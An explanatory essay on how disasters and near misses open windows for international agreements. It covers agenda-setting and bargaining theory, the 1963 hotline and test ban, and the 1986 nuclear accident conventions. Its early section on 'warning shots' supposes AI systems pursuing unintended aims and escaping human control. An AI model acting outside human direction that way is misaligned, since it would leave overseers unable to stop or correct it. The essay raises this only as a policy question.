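# Disasters, near misses and international agreements: when shocks produce cooperation, and whether AI would give a survivable one in time

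## What focusing events are and how they can free a stalled agreement

International agreements are usually slow to make because governments have to accept that a problem exists and settle who will do what about it, and each of them has opponents at home. Levy, Young and Zürn (1995), in *The Study of International Regimes*, noted that it is not unusual for states to take two decades or more to agree on terms, with Antarctica and the northern fur seal among their examples. Other agreements have gone from deadlock or neglect to a finished text in months, and in several well-known cases a disaster came just before. Governments adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents within five months of the Chernobyl explosion in 1986. The same thing happens within countries. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, the United States Congress had failed for fourteen years to pass a law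 on cleaning up oil spills. It passed one the following year, and Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, credits public outrage over the visible damage.

The *agreement lag* is the time from a shock to the adoption of the agreement credited to it. Adoption means only that negotiators have settled the text. A *binding agreement*, unlike a declaration, voluntary standard or pledge, creates obligations under international law. It binds the states that have joined it only from its *entry into force*, which often comes long after adoption. Even when the agreement lag is short, a long time may therefore pass before any state has to act.

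### Focusing events, near misses and warning shots

A *focusing event* is a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws the attention of the public and policymakers to a problem at the same time. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in 1984 and applied it loosely to crises and disasters, symbols that catch on, and even a policymaker's own experience of a problem. Thomas Birkland later narrowed it to events with a definite time and place. His full definition, as set out in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), requires that the harm, actual or threatened, fall on an identifiable area or community, and that officials and the public learn of it almost simultaneously. DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 does not meet this definition, because it spread over months and across the whole world, and experts had expected something like it. It still dominated the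 agenda of Congress.

Birkland also speaks of *potential* focusing events, because nobody can tell on the day whether an event will hold attention. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) concedes that researchers judge how "focal" an event was only in hindsight, by looking at what happened to the agenda over roughly the next two years.

A *near miss* is an event that almost became a catastrophe but did little or none of the harm it threatened. People often become less cautious after one. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied reactions in three settings: households deciding whether to evacuate before a hurricane, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season, and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw an earlier escape as a disaster that did not occur went on to underestimate the danger and take more risks,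 while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to take precautions. The first interpretation is much more common, according to AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for workplace safety specialists. For a near miss to prompt precautions, somebody therefore has to make the case that luck, not good management, prevented the harm.

*Warning shot* is a term from debates about artificial intelligence and other threats to human survival, and writers disagree about what it covers. A topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, limits it to a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of extinction by making people worry about later catastrophes, and calls lesser alarms "warning signs". *Preparing for a Warning Shot*, a post on the same site, applies it to any public display of misalignment (an AI system acting on aims its makers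 did not intend) that does not end humanity. Most of this writing describes an event that shows a much larger danger is real but leaves people able to act on it. For AI, that danger is usually *loss of control*, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. Whether people can still act depends on the *lead time* between the first unmistakable AI disaster and the point after which they could no longer stop a worse one.

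These categories overlap. A near miss can be a warning shot, but it isn't a focusing event if officials keep it secret. A flood can dominate the news for weeks but warn only of more floods. Whether an event was a near miss depends mostly on engineering or circumstance, while whether it was a focusing event or a warning shot depends partly on how people respond. That is a reason to distrust anyone who applies those two labels confidently in the first week.

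### Problems, solutions and politics

Kingdon drew on interviews with people working on American health and transport policy to develop a theory of how governments come to act. The theory describes three "streams" that flow through a political system more or less independently. The problem stream contains the conditions that people want government to deal with. Officials learn of these from indicators such as accident rates, feedback on existing programmes and focusing events. The policy stream contains proposals, which experts, officials and campaigners draft and redraft whether or not anybody in power is listening. The politics stream consists of elections, the strength of interest groups and what politicians take to be the national mood.

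Major change becomes possible in a *policy window*, the short period in which a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide. Somebody still has to connect the three, and Kingdon calls the person or group who does so a *policy entrepreneur*. They have a proposal ready and push it when a window opens. One condition for their success, according to *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* by Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, is that the solution exists before they draw attention to the problem. This is because attention tends to jump to another subject before anyone can work out a solution from scratch (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016).

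The American reaction to the attacks of September 11, 2001 shows how far a government can go in adopting a ready-made solution before it investigates the causes of a disaster. The USA Patriot Act widened police and intelligence powers, and the political right had wanted most of its provisions for years. Congress passed it long before the creation of the official commission on the attacks, which reported in 2004.

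A window does not guarantee a law. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews later work that splits Kingdon's window in two. A problem and a proposal come together in an "agenda window", but the proposal's adoption depends on the balance of parties, bargaining and vetoes in a separate "decision window". One revision of that model holds that the agenda window often produces only a commitment to do something. Summit communiqués often contain commitments of this kind.

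Kingdon was also describing a single government. A treaty needs policy windows to open in several countries at once. Elections and shifts in public mood seldom do this because they happen at different times in different countries. A disaster televised around the world on the same evening is one of the few things that can. But governments may draw different lessons from it. Birkland notes that after the 2011 tsunami and nuclear accident at Fukushima, debates about nuclear power revived in the United States and Europe and reached different conclusions.

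### How an event changes the contest

In quiet times, a small group of officials, legislators and companies tends to control policy on a subject like tanker safety, and it prefers to keep it that way. After a focusing event, heavy press coverage, most of it hostile, brings other people into the debate. Those who already wanted change can now argue that the event would not have happened, or would have done less harm, "if only" the government had adopted their proposal. In Birkland's account, they then try to draw a larger audience into the conflict, while the established group tries to contain it.

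The Exxon Valdez hearings show both tactics. Environmental groups testified before congressional committees much more often than they had before the spill, and they were more likely to mention spills by name. Oil companies testified less often, and when they did, they talked about oil spills in general and avoided linking the problem to the Exxon Valdez. In the American debate on school shootings, the National Rifle Association and its allies argue against acting quickly. They say it is wrong to exploit a tragedy, and they warn against laws made in the heat of emotion.

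Delay is a sound tactic for defenders of the status quo because they can wait, while supporters of change have to win before people stop paying attention. In 1972, Anthony Downs described this loss of attention as part of an "issue-attention cycle", in which a burst of alarm gives way to a growing awareness of what the remedies would cost, and interest fades. Birkland is less fatalistic and holds that some events leave lasting institutions behind. But DeLeo and colleagues point out that many disasters fail to mobilise people in the way that usually accompanies a change of agenda.

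Birkland has also revised his earlier claim that an event brings causes into focus and so narrows the argument over remedies. He now thinks it does something closer to the reverse at first. After the shootings at Columbine High School in 1999, Americans blamed guns, video games, parents and school budgets, among much else. Congress settled on tougher penalties and money for school security and violence prevention, all of which it had the power to legislate. If international bodies behave similarly, the agreement that follows a disaster will probably reflect what the available forum can adopt as much as what caused the disaster. Some ambiguity about the cause may even help negotiators compromise. Birkland suggests that an event with one undeniable cause could make compromise harder, because the interests it threatens would resist more strongly.

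### Why agreements stall, and what a shock can change

The theory of focusing events explains how a subject gets attention, but it explains less about why states already paying attention fail to agree. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that nearly all attempts at cooperation run into two problems in succession. States first have to bargain over which deal to adopt, because there are usually several that every state would prefer to no deal, and the states rank them differently. Then they have to stop one another from cheating on the deal.

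Fearon treats the bargaining as a war of attrition. Two states each hold out for the version they like better, both pay for the delay, and the first to give up concedes the terms. If deals are worth between 0 and 1 to each side, the expected wait, when the dispute does not end at once, is

T = g ÷ [d × (1 + k₁ + k₂ − g)]

where g is the gap in value between the two deals, d is the rate at which the states discount the future, and k₁ and k₂ are what each of them loses per year by having no agreement. A wider gap means a longer wait. Higher costs of having no agreement shorten it. The awkward result concerns d. Patient states, for whom d is small, are the ones best able to sustain an agreement, since they care about the future benefits that cheating would destroy. They also have most to gain from holding out for better terms, so they take longest to reach one.

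Of the obstacles to agreement, a shock is best able to remove disagreement about the risk. States that doubt a danger see little worth bargaining over. Fearon writes that new scientific knowledge is one thing that can open up deals where none seemed worthwhile, and gives the 1979 convention on transboundary air pollution and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as examples. A disaster can do the same in a day, but only if there is *attribution*, meaning that someone establishes who or what caused the event, to a standard the states concerned accept.

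Unequal costs are harder to remove. If one country would bear most of the expense of a new rule, it will still bear most of it after the disaster. But a shock can raise k₁ and k₂, which makes holding out more painful. In Fearon's model, the state that loses less from having no agreement has more bargaining power, so a disaster that hits one country may hasten a deal but also give that country worse terms. Lopsided deals are harder to enforce, because the state with the worse terms has more reason to renege.

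Fear that others will cheat depends on how quickly states can detect a violation, how much a violator gains in the meantime, and how much everybody loses if the agreement collapses. A disaster can make governments recognize how large that loss would be. It does not by itself make violations easier to detect, but frightened governments may accept inspectors they had previously refused.

Domestic opponents delay agreements even when no foreign government objects. Each new offer has to satisfy ministries and interest groups at home, and Fearon suggests that the effort of building this consensus is one reason leaders hold their positions instead of making gradual concessions. Levy and colleagues describe negotiators as playing a "two-level game", bargaining internationally and domestically at the same time. A shock can put the domestic opponents on the defensive for a while, and their best response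 is to wait until the pressure fades, as the oil companies and the gun lobby understood.

### An illustration: the signing threshold

A small calculation shows how a shock to beliefs can turn a refusal into a signature. The numbers are invented. Suppose that a state signs an agreement when

p × r × L > c

where p is the probability that the state's leaders assign to the harm, L is the loss if it happens, r is the share of that loss which the agreement would avert, and c is the cost of joining. Let L be 200 billion dollars, r 0.25 and c 2 billion dollars. The agreement would avert 50 billion dollars of loss if the harm came, so the state signs once p exceeds 2 ÷ 50, or 4%.

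At p = 1%, the expected benefit is half a billion dollars, less than the agreement's 2 billion dollar cost, so the state refuses. If a disaster elsewhere raises p to 5%, the benefit becomes 2.5 billion and the state signs, even if the danger has not changed. Better drafting would not have been enough before the disaster, because at p = 1% even an agreement that averted the entire loss would be worth exactly what it cost. Policy entrepreneurs can spend years designing rules that do more (a higher r) and cost less (a lower c) and still need something to raise p.

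The formula assumes that one state's signature decides whether the agreement exists, and it ignores cheating. Suppose that a fifth of the protection comes from this state's own compliance and the rest from everyone else's. Once the others are complying, secretly breaking the rules saves the state 2 billion dollars and costs it only half a billion in expected losses. It would comply without outside pressure only if p rose above 20%. Between 4% and 20%, a wide range, a frightened government therefore has good reason to sign and an equally good reason to cheat. Only monitoring and the threat of retaliation, which the shock does not provide, can make compliance worthwhile in that range.

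The formula also treats p as constant, but p falls as attention fades. If half of the increase wore off each year, p would drop back below 4% after about five months. A government that signed in time might then face a ratification vote in a legislature that no longer saw a need for the agreement. And p may hardly rise at all. A near miss lowers it if people find the outcome reassuring. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a study in which sceptics about AI expected to raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.10% to 0.25%, even after a series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than 10 billion dollars of damage. By the arithmetic above, 0.25% would be more than enough for a loss as large as human extinction. Yet sceptics with such an estimate do not demand drastic action, which suggests that people do not weigh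 very large losses as the formula assumes.

### The problem of proof

Cases in which an agreement followed a disaster are easy to find because the agreement made them famous. Cairney and Zahariadis observe that many windows for major change open and most close unused, and the unused ones leave little for historians to write about. Birkland acknowledges a similar problem in his own field, where scholars tend to study subjects that are prone to disasters and so may be choosing their cases by the outcome. In Fearon's model, states have no reason to negotiate seriously over an agreement that they expect to be unenforceable. The stalled talks that a shock could rescue are therefore disproportionately ones that had a fair chance anyway, which biases the cases further.

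People can also credit a shock with a change that was already happening. Birkland cites research by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones which found that the closed circle of officials and legislators who promoted nuclear power in the United States had collapsed by 1974, and that the civilian nuclear option was effectively dead by then. Yet many people believe that the industry stopped growing because of the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania in 1979.

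Whether a shock deserves credit for an agreement, then, depends on whether negotiators already had a draft, whether the talks were moving before the event, and what happened after comparable events elsewhere. Fourteen years of failure to pass the oil spill law are good evidence that the deadlock was real and that the Exxon Valdez broke it. But Congress had also been arguing over remedies since the mid-1970s, and a spill of the same size in a country that had never discussed the matter might have led only to a clean-up.

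## The Cuban Missile Crisis, the Moscow–Washington hotline and the 1963 test ban

In October 1962, American reconnaissance planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, which his administration called a "quarantine", and demanded that the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, remove the missiles. Khrushchev agreed on 28 October, six days after Kennedy made the demand public. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. The crisis killed very few people. The best-known victim was an American U-2 pilot whose plane was shot down over Cuba by a Soviet missile crew on 27 October.

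Within ten months of the crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum setting up the hotline (20 June 1963) and, with Britain, the Partial Test Ban Treaty (5 August 1963). These agreements are the usual evidence that a near miss can produce cooperation without mass harm. The evidence that the crisis led to the agreement is much stronger for the hotline than for the test ban.

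### How the letters travelled

Kennedy and Khrushchev could not reach each other directly. Their messages went through embassies and over ordinary commercial telegraph lines, according to a 1963 New York Times report quoted in Dead Presidents Daily's *The Hot Line Established* (2007), and clerks and translators had to process them at each end.

Khrushchev's letter of 26 October took eleven and a half hours to get from the American embassy in Moscow to the White House, and most of the delay came after it had been translated. A messenger brought the letter to the embassy at 4:43 p.m., which was 9:43 a.m. in Washington. The embassy's telegram containing the translation is marked 7 p.m. Moscow time, so the translation took a little over two hours. The source note in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961-1963, Volume XI* records that the first section arrived in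 Washington at 6 p.m. and the last at 9 p.m. The department passed the text to the White House at 9:15 p.m. Popular accounts, such as Maranzani (2013), in *In Case of Emergency*, slightly exaggerate the delay by putting it at more than twelve hours. Other messages moved faster, but Time magazine reported in 1963 that some exchanges had taken as long as seven hours.

In his letter, *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), Khrushchev remarked that exchanging opinions "at such a distance, even in the form of secret letters" would add little to what each side had already said. He offered to send no more weapons to Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. The next day, before Kennedy had replied, a second message arrived with stiffer terms, and this time the Soviet government made it public at once (Fursenko and Naftali, *KGB documents*). Kennedy's advisers now had two offers to choose between.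 They had also noticed that Khrushchev's letter contradicted his reply to U Thant, the acting secretary-general of the United Nations, and they spent part of a meeting trying to work out which he had written first.

Improvised channels added to the uncertainty. John Scali, an American television correspondent, met Aleksandr Feklisov, a KGB officer from the Soviet embassy. For 25 years historians generally assumed that the Kremlin had used Feklisov to test a proposal, but he denied this at a conference in Moscow in 1989.

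Public broadcast was the fastest channel either leader had. On 28 October, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, sent a ciphered telegram to Anatoly Dobrynin, the ambassador in Washington. It told him to let the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, know that a favourable answer would come by radio (Gromyko, 1962, *Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko's Instructions to the USSR Ambassador to the USA*). Moscow then broadcast the answer, and the Soviet news agency TASS sent out an English text. In the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962), President Kennedy explained that he was answering the broadcast because the official text had not yet reached him. The White House gave his reply to the press at 4:35 p.m., half an hour before the telegram containing it left for Moscow.

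Kennedy and Khrushchev had no channel that was both fast and private. Allies and domestic opponents could hear a broadcast, so Kennedy could not use one to bargain over the missiles in Turkey. Instead, Robert Kennedy discussed them alone with Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, on the night of 27 October. According to *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (1962), Robert Kennedy also gave him a direct White House telephone number. Dobrynin still had to send his report of the conversation by Western Union, which collected telegrams by bicycle, according to AwesomeStories' retelling in *The Secret Deal*.

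### A proposal both governments had already made

The strategist Thomas Schelling had suggested a direct link in 1958, four years before the crisis. Jess Gorkin, editor of the American magazine *Parade*, pressed the idea on both presidential candidates in 1960 and on Khrushchev during a visit to the United States. Officials in both countries objected, according to 27east's *High-Stakes Hotline*, and the idea went no further. The American objectors included people in the State Department and the armed forces.

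By the summer of 1962 both governments had formally proposed better communications between heads of government. According to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, the United States included "rapid and reliable communications" in a draft disarmament treaty in April, and the Soviet Union added something similar to its own draft on 16 July. But these were drafts for "general and complete disarmament", the abolition of most of the world's armed forces, and the Soviet measures were not separable from the rest of the Soviet programme. The two sides therefore could not adopt the link they agreed on without also agreeing on everything else.

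On 12 December 1962, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States gave the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, a negotiating forum in Geneva, a paper on reducing the risk of accidental war. It proposed several measures that governments could adopt together or separately, including a direct communications link between Moscow and Washington. The Soviet Union accepted the link separately on 5 April 1963. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, describes it as the first exception to the Cold War stalemate in arms control.

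The hotline is an unusually clear case of a shock breaking a deadlock. The proposal already existed, and the crisis exposed the exact fault it was meant to correct. It also avoided the two problems that Fearon identified in international bargaining. Neither government stood to gain much more than the other, and neither had much temptation to cheat, since a government that neglected its end of the line would lose the use of it. Signing required so little of either government that even a modest estimate of the danger should have been enough to meet the signing threshold. The fact that it still took a crisis suggests that the obstacle was mostly inattention, official caution and the habit of tying small measures to large ones.

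### The memorandum and the machine

The main text of the agreement, reproduced in FAS's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), is three short paragraphs. The governments agreed to set up a link "for use in time of emergency" as soon as they technically could. Each took responsibility for the equipment on its own territory, for keeping it working continuously, and for delivering messages promptly to its head of government. The memorandum entered into force on the day it was signed, without waiting for legislative approval.

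An annex set out the technical arrangements. Moscow would write in Russian and Washington in English, which left translation to the receiving side. Each country gave the other four sets of teleprinters in its own alphabet, with spare parts for a year. The United States sold the Soviet Union the encoding machines for the Moscow end. Each government also made the key tapes the other needed to decode its messages and delivered them through its embassy. This let the two governments exchange secret messages without revealing their military ciphers to each other.

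The hotline's main line was a telegraph cable from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup, according to the State Department's account in *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. Operators exchanged test messages in August, and the hotline went into service on 30 August 1963, ten months after the crisis. The cable was not especially secure physically, and a Finnish farmer once cut it with a bulldozer, according to the Crypto Museum.

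The hotline used teleprinters, not a red telephone. Time reported that Kennedy preferred them because he thought a few heated words over a telephone might lead to war. In his speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, he said the link would help each side avoid "dangerous delays, misunderstandings, and misreadings of the other's actions" in a crisis.

The hotline's first serious test came in June 1967, when Israel fought Egypt, Jordan and Syria. The United States supported Israel and the Soviet Union supported the Arab states. Neither superpower used the hotline in the tense weeks before the war, but their leaders exchanged twenty messages once it began. According to the State Department's account, the link prevented a misunderstanding about American fleet movements in the Mediterranean. But Miller, who draws on the declassified messages, concludes that the hotline intensified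 the crisis on 10 June. That day the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to threaten military action unless Israel stopped within hours, and President Lyndon Johnson responded by ordering the American Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast.

Kosygin could presumably have sent the same threat by another route, but the hotline guaranteed that it arrived quickly and that Johnson knew who had sent it. Such a channel is as useful to leaders who want to apply pressure as it is to those who want to avoid a war. During the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, the American national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, helped draft a hotline message that was meant, by his own account, to keep up the pressure on Moscow.

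Still, both countries have modernised the link several times, and other governments have copied it widely. Moscow set up similar lines with France in 1966 and Britain in 1967, and the United States and China set one up in 1998. The channel for AI incidents that Washington announced with Beijing in 2026 is a similar arrangement.

### Five years of talks about testing

The test ban has a longer history, which begins with an actual disaster. On 1 March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific was far more powerful than its designers expected. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. Within weeks of the test, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. Over the next few years scientists found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, in milk and in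 children's teeth, and a large protest movement grew in several countries.

Formal negotiations between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958, and all three stopped testing while they talked. The difficulty was detecting underground tests. Other countries can detect a test in the air from a great distance by sampling its debris, but a small underground test produces little except a tremor, which can look like an earthquake. The American government therefore wanted the right to inspect suspicious sites. The Soviet government regarded such inspections as espionage and would accept very few. This dispute was still unresolved when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The United States followed, and in 1962 governments set off more nuclear explosions than in any other year.

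One way round the problem was to leave underground tests out. In April 1959, President Eisenhower suggested starting with a ban on tests in the atmosphere, but Khrushchev refused. On 27 August 1962, the United States and Britain proposed two draft treaties in Geneva. One banned all tests and provided for inspections. The other banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and needed no inspectors. The Soviet Union rejected both. It would accept the partial ban only if the three governments also stopped underground tests while they negotiated a ban on them.

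The partial draft was very close to the treaty that all three governments signed a year later, and it existed about seven weeks before Kennedy learned of the missiles in Cuba. The leaders were also already discussing testing in private letters, such as Khrushchev's to Kennedy of 28 September 1962. If the crisis contributed anything, it was Soviet willingness to sign, because the idea, the text and the contact between the leaders all predated it.

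### From the crisis to the treaty

On 28 October, the day the crisis ended, both leaders connected it to nuclear arms control. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on their exchange quotes Khrushchev's wish to continue discussing a prohibition of nuclear weapons and Kennedy's answer that they should give priority to stopping their spread and to "the great effort for a nuclear test ban". The two governments then returned to negotiating a full test ban and to their old dispute over inspections. In December, Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year, about as many as the Soviet Union had offered in 1960, because he believed American negotiators had indicated that this would be enough. Kennedy's government asked for eight to ten and later came down to seven. Khrushchev felt deceived, and by the spring of 1963 the talks had stalled again.

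The 1963 test ban makes this earlier failure easy to overlook. Even in the months just after the crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev could not close a gap of four inspections a year. Fear of war had made both men keener on an agreement, but it had not made underground tests easier to detect, given Khrushchev a reason to trust American inspectors, or persuaded the United States Senate to accept a ban without inspections.

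The talks revived in June, when Kennedy announced new negotiations in Moscow in his American University speech. He also asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and promised that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. On 2 July, speaking in East Berlin, Khrushchev accepted a ban that left out underground tests. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and finished in ten days. The foreign ministers signed the treaty on 5 August, the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, and it entered into force on 10 October.

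The treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It permits them underground if the radioactive debris stays within the country's own borders. The negotiators reached agreement by limiting the ban to tests that each party could already detect from outside the other's territory with existing instruments, so the treaty has no inspectors.

### How much was due to the crisis

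Concern about fallout led to the test ban negotiations and shaped the treaty, which banned the kinds of tests that contaminated milk far from the test sites. But the public had feared fallout for most of a decade without getting a treaty, so that fear alone cannot explain why the treaty came in 1963. Both governments had also just completed large series of atmospheric tests, so they could stop for a while with little disadvantage.

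Kennedy's speech fits the timing better. It came with a concession, the promise about atmospheric tests, and gave Khrushchev something to show sceptical colleagues. However, Khrushchev had agreed to receive the American and British negotiators shortly before Kennedy spoke. The speech probably improved the mood of a meeting that would have taken place anyway.

Of the explanations for the test ban, the Soviet quarrel with China fits the timing best. A Chinese delegation was in Moscow from 5 to 20 July 1963 to repair relations between the two Communist parties, but the talks broke down just as the test ban negotiations were succeeding. Until then, Khrushchev's dealings with the West had drawn Chinese accusations of weakness. Once the breach was open, he had less to lose from such dealings, and a treaty against testing would embarrass a Chinese government that was building its first bomb. China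 denounced the treaty, and in October 1964 it exploded that bomb.

These causes were connected, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The crisis deepened the quarrel between China and the Soviet Union, because Chinese leaders attacked Khrushchev first for recklessness in sending the missiles and then for cowardice in withdrawing them. Kennedy drew on the crisis to argue for the speech's main theme, that the United States and the Soviet Union had a common interest in avoiding war. His success over Cuba also made it harder for opponents at home to call him soft.

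Without the crisis, there would probably have been no hotline in 1963, though there might well have been one later in the decade. What would have happened to the test ban is much less certain. A draft already existed, there was public pressure, and the Soviet–Chinese quarrel was worsening, so a partial ban could have come without the crisis, perhaps a few years later. The crisis seems to have brought it forward.

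### A shared lesson or a cheap bargain

On a generous reading, the near miss taught Kennedy and Khrushchev at the same time that they could lose control of a crisis. On 26 October, Khrushchev compared the crisis to a knot that neither side would be able to untie if both kept pulling. Two days later, Kennedy wrote that events had come close to "unmanageable". On this reading, the two leaders then got into the habit of negotiating on small matters and moved on to large ones. The Option Space, a newsletter that compares historical warning shots with possible ones from AI, describes the hotline and the test ban as scaffolding for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and for SALT I, the first agreements limiting American and Soviet missiles, in 1972.

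There is some evidence for this. The preamble of the Non-Proliferation Treaty refers to the test ban, and the delegations negotiating SALT set up the working group that modernised the hotline in 1971. But five years passed between the 1963 agreements and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and nine before SALT I. Much else happened in between, including Khrushchev's fall and China's first nuclear test.

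On a harsher reading, the two governments agreed only to measures that required little sacrifice. The hotline needed some cable and a few teleprinters. The test ban let the weapons laboratories keep working, and the American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it only after Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground tests. Each superpower carried out roughly twice as many nuclear tests after the treaty as before it. The treaty also removed much of the public pressure for a complete ban by moving the explosions out of sight. Governments did not adopt a complete ban until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

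Both sides also drew less peaceful lessons from the crisis. Soviet officials concluded that they had to retreat because they had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States. Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, reportedly told an American negotiator that his country would never let this happen again. The Soviet Union had a few dozen intercontinental missiles in 1962 and more than a thousand by the end of the decade. Curtis LeMay, the head of the US Air Force, considered the settlement a defeat and wanted to attack Cuba even after Khrushchev had backed down. The Soviet build-up may nevertheless have helped make SALT I possible, because Moscow had little interest in freezing an inferior position.

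Historians disagree about what produced the test ban, but few would now attribute it to the Cuban crisis alone. Lawrence Wittner, in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), gives much of the credit to the worldwide movement against nuclear weapons. Marc Trachtenberg, in *A Constructed Peace* (1999), treats the treaty as part of a settlement over Germany, since West Germany's signature helped confirm that it would not acquire nuclear weapons. Vojtech Mastny (2008) asked whether the treaty was a missed opportunity for a wider relaxation of tension. Historians disagree far less about the hotline. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* calls it "no coincidence" that the memorandum came within months of the crisis, and the sequence of proposals supports that.

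A near miss can be enough, at least for a modest agreement, but the conditions in this case were favourable. The two leaders could decide for their governments. Both had watched the danger grow from day to day and knew that their own choices had helped create it, so they were unlikely to see their escape as proof that the system was safe. Tinsley and colleagues found people drawing that conclusion after milder scares. There was also no need for an investigation to establish what had happened or who was responsible.

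They could only learn from the dangers they knew about, though. On 27 October, American ships dropped depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow. According to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, the captain thought war might have begun and prepared to fire a nuclear torpedo, but the flotilla's chief of staff, Vasily Arkhipov, happened to be aboard and refused consent. American officials did not learn for decades that the submarine carried such a weapon. The incident played no part in the 1963 negotiations, and the hotline could not have reached the submarine.

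## Chernobyl and the 1986 conventions, compared with Three Mile Island and Fukushima

At 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, an explosion destroyed one of the four reactors at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. The missile crisis had been a near miss, but Chernobyl was a disaster, and much of the fallout landed in other countries. On 26 September, the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and monitors the peaceful use of nuclear energy, adopted two binding agreements. One requires governments to warn others of a nuclear accident that may affect them, and the other sets the terms on which governments can request and give help.

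Few treaties have followed a disaster so quickly, but neither convention requires governments to run their reactors safely. Two other famous nuclear accidents, at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011, did not lead to new treaties. The same agency and many of the same governments dealt with all three accidents, which makes it easier to tell what was special about Chernobyl.

### From the explosion to the treaties

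The operators were testing whether a turbine could supply power as it slowed down, until the backup generators started. According to *Nuclear Power Safety*, a report by Congress's auditor, the US General Accounting Office, they ran the reactor at dangerously low power, switched off some safety systems and withdrew most of the control rods, which restrain the chain reaction. When the power surged, they could not stop it. The explosion blew the reactor open, and the fire in its graphite core carried radioactive dust and gas high into the air.

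For two days the Soviet government told other countries nothing. On the morning of Monday 28 April, a radiation alarm went off at Forsmark, a nuclear power station on the Swedish coast, and the staff at first suspected a leak in their own plant. Reports of raised radiation reached the national authority at about 10 a.m., and its emergency task force met half an hour later, according to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986). The wind direction soon pointed to the Soviet Union. *Time* reported that Soviet officials denied for six hours that anything had happened. At 9 p.m. a newsreader on Moscow television read a four-sentence statement acknowledging that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl. The statement did not include how much radiation had escaped or where it was going.

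The Soviet leaders knew more than this. A record translated for the National Security Archive (1986) shows that the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, had discussed the accident that day and ordered a press announcement. At half past ten the next morning it heard a fuller report. One member, Vorotnikov, wrote in his diary that the reactor was "practically destroyed", that more than a hundred people were in hospital and that the radioactive cloud was spreading (*April 29, 1986 Politburo Session Notes*, 1986).

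On 30 April, the White House called on the Soviet Union "to fulfil its international obligations" by informing the world, according to the Bulgarian news agency BTA. But no general treaty obliged the Soviet government to report the accident. Lawyers could argue that customary international law required a warning, but no text binding on the Soviet Union specified whom it had to warn, what information it had to give or how soon.

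After Chernobyl, governments moved quickly to write agreements on notification and assistance. Australia proposed them in early May 1986, and West Germany pressed for a special meeting of the IAEA's Board of Governors. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, called for an international system of nuclear safety in a speech on 14 May. On 21 May, the Board decided to convene government experts to draft the two agreements, and they met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), which contains the drafts and a record of the final session, lists participants from 62 states. In late August, Soviet scientists presented a long report on the accident to an IAEA conference. On 26 September, a special session of the agency's General Conference adopted both conventions.

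The notification convention entered into force on 27 October 1986 and the assistance convention on 26 February 1987. These dates make the response look more complete than it was, because each convention needed the consent of only three states, and a state could consent just by signing. Argentina's expert complained that a government might bind itself through "mere silence", by forgetting to add that its signature was subject to ratification. The United States signed both conventions the day they were adopted but did not ratify them until September 1988.

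### What the notification convention requires

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) takes up about five pages in the Centre for International Law's unofficial copy. Article 1 sets three conditions for the duty to notify. The accident must involve facilities or activities of a state that has joined the convention, or of people or companies under its jurisdiction or control. It must release radioactive material, or be likely to. The release must also have crossed a border, or be able to, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance" for another state. The article covers any nuclear reactor "wherever located", including those on ships and satellites. It also covers fuel plants, waste sites, the transport of nuclear fuel, and radioactive materials in medicine, farming, industry and research.

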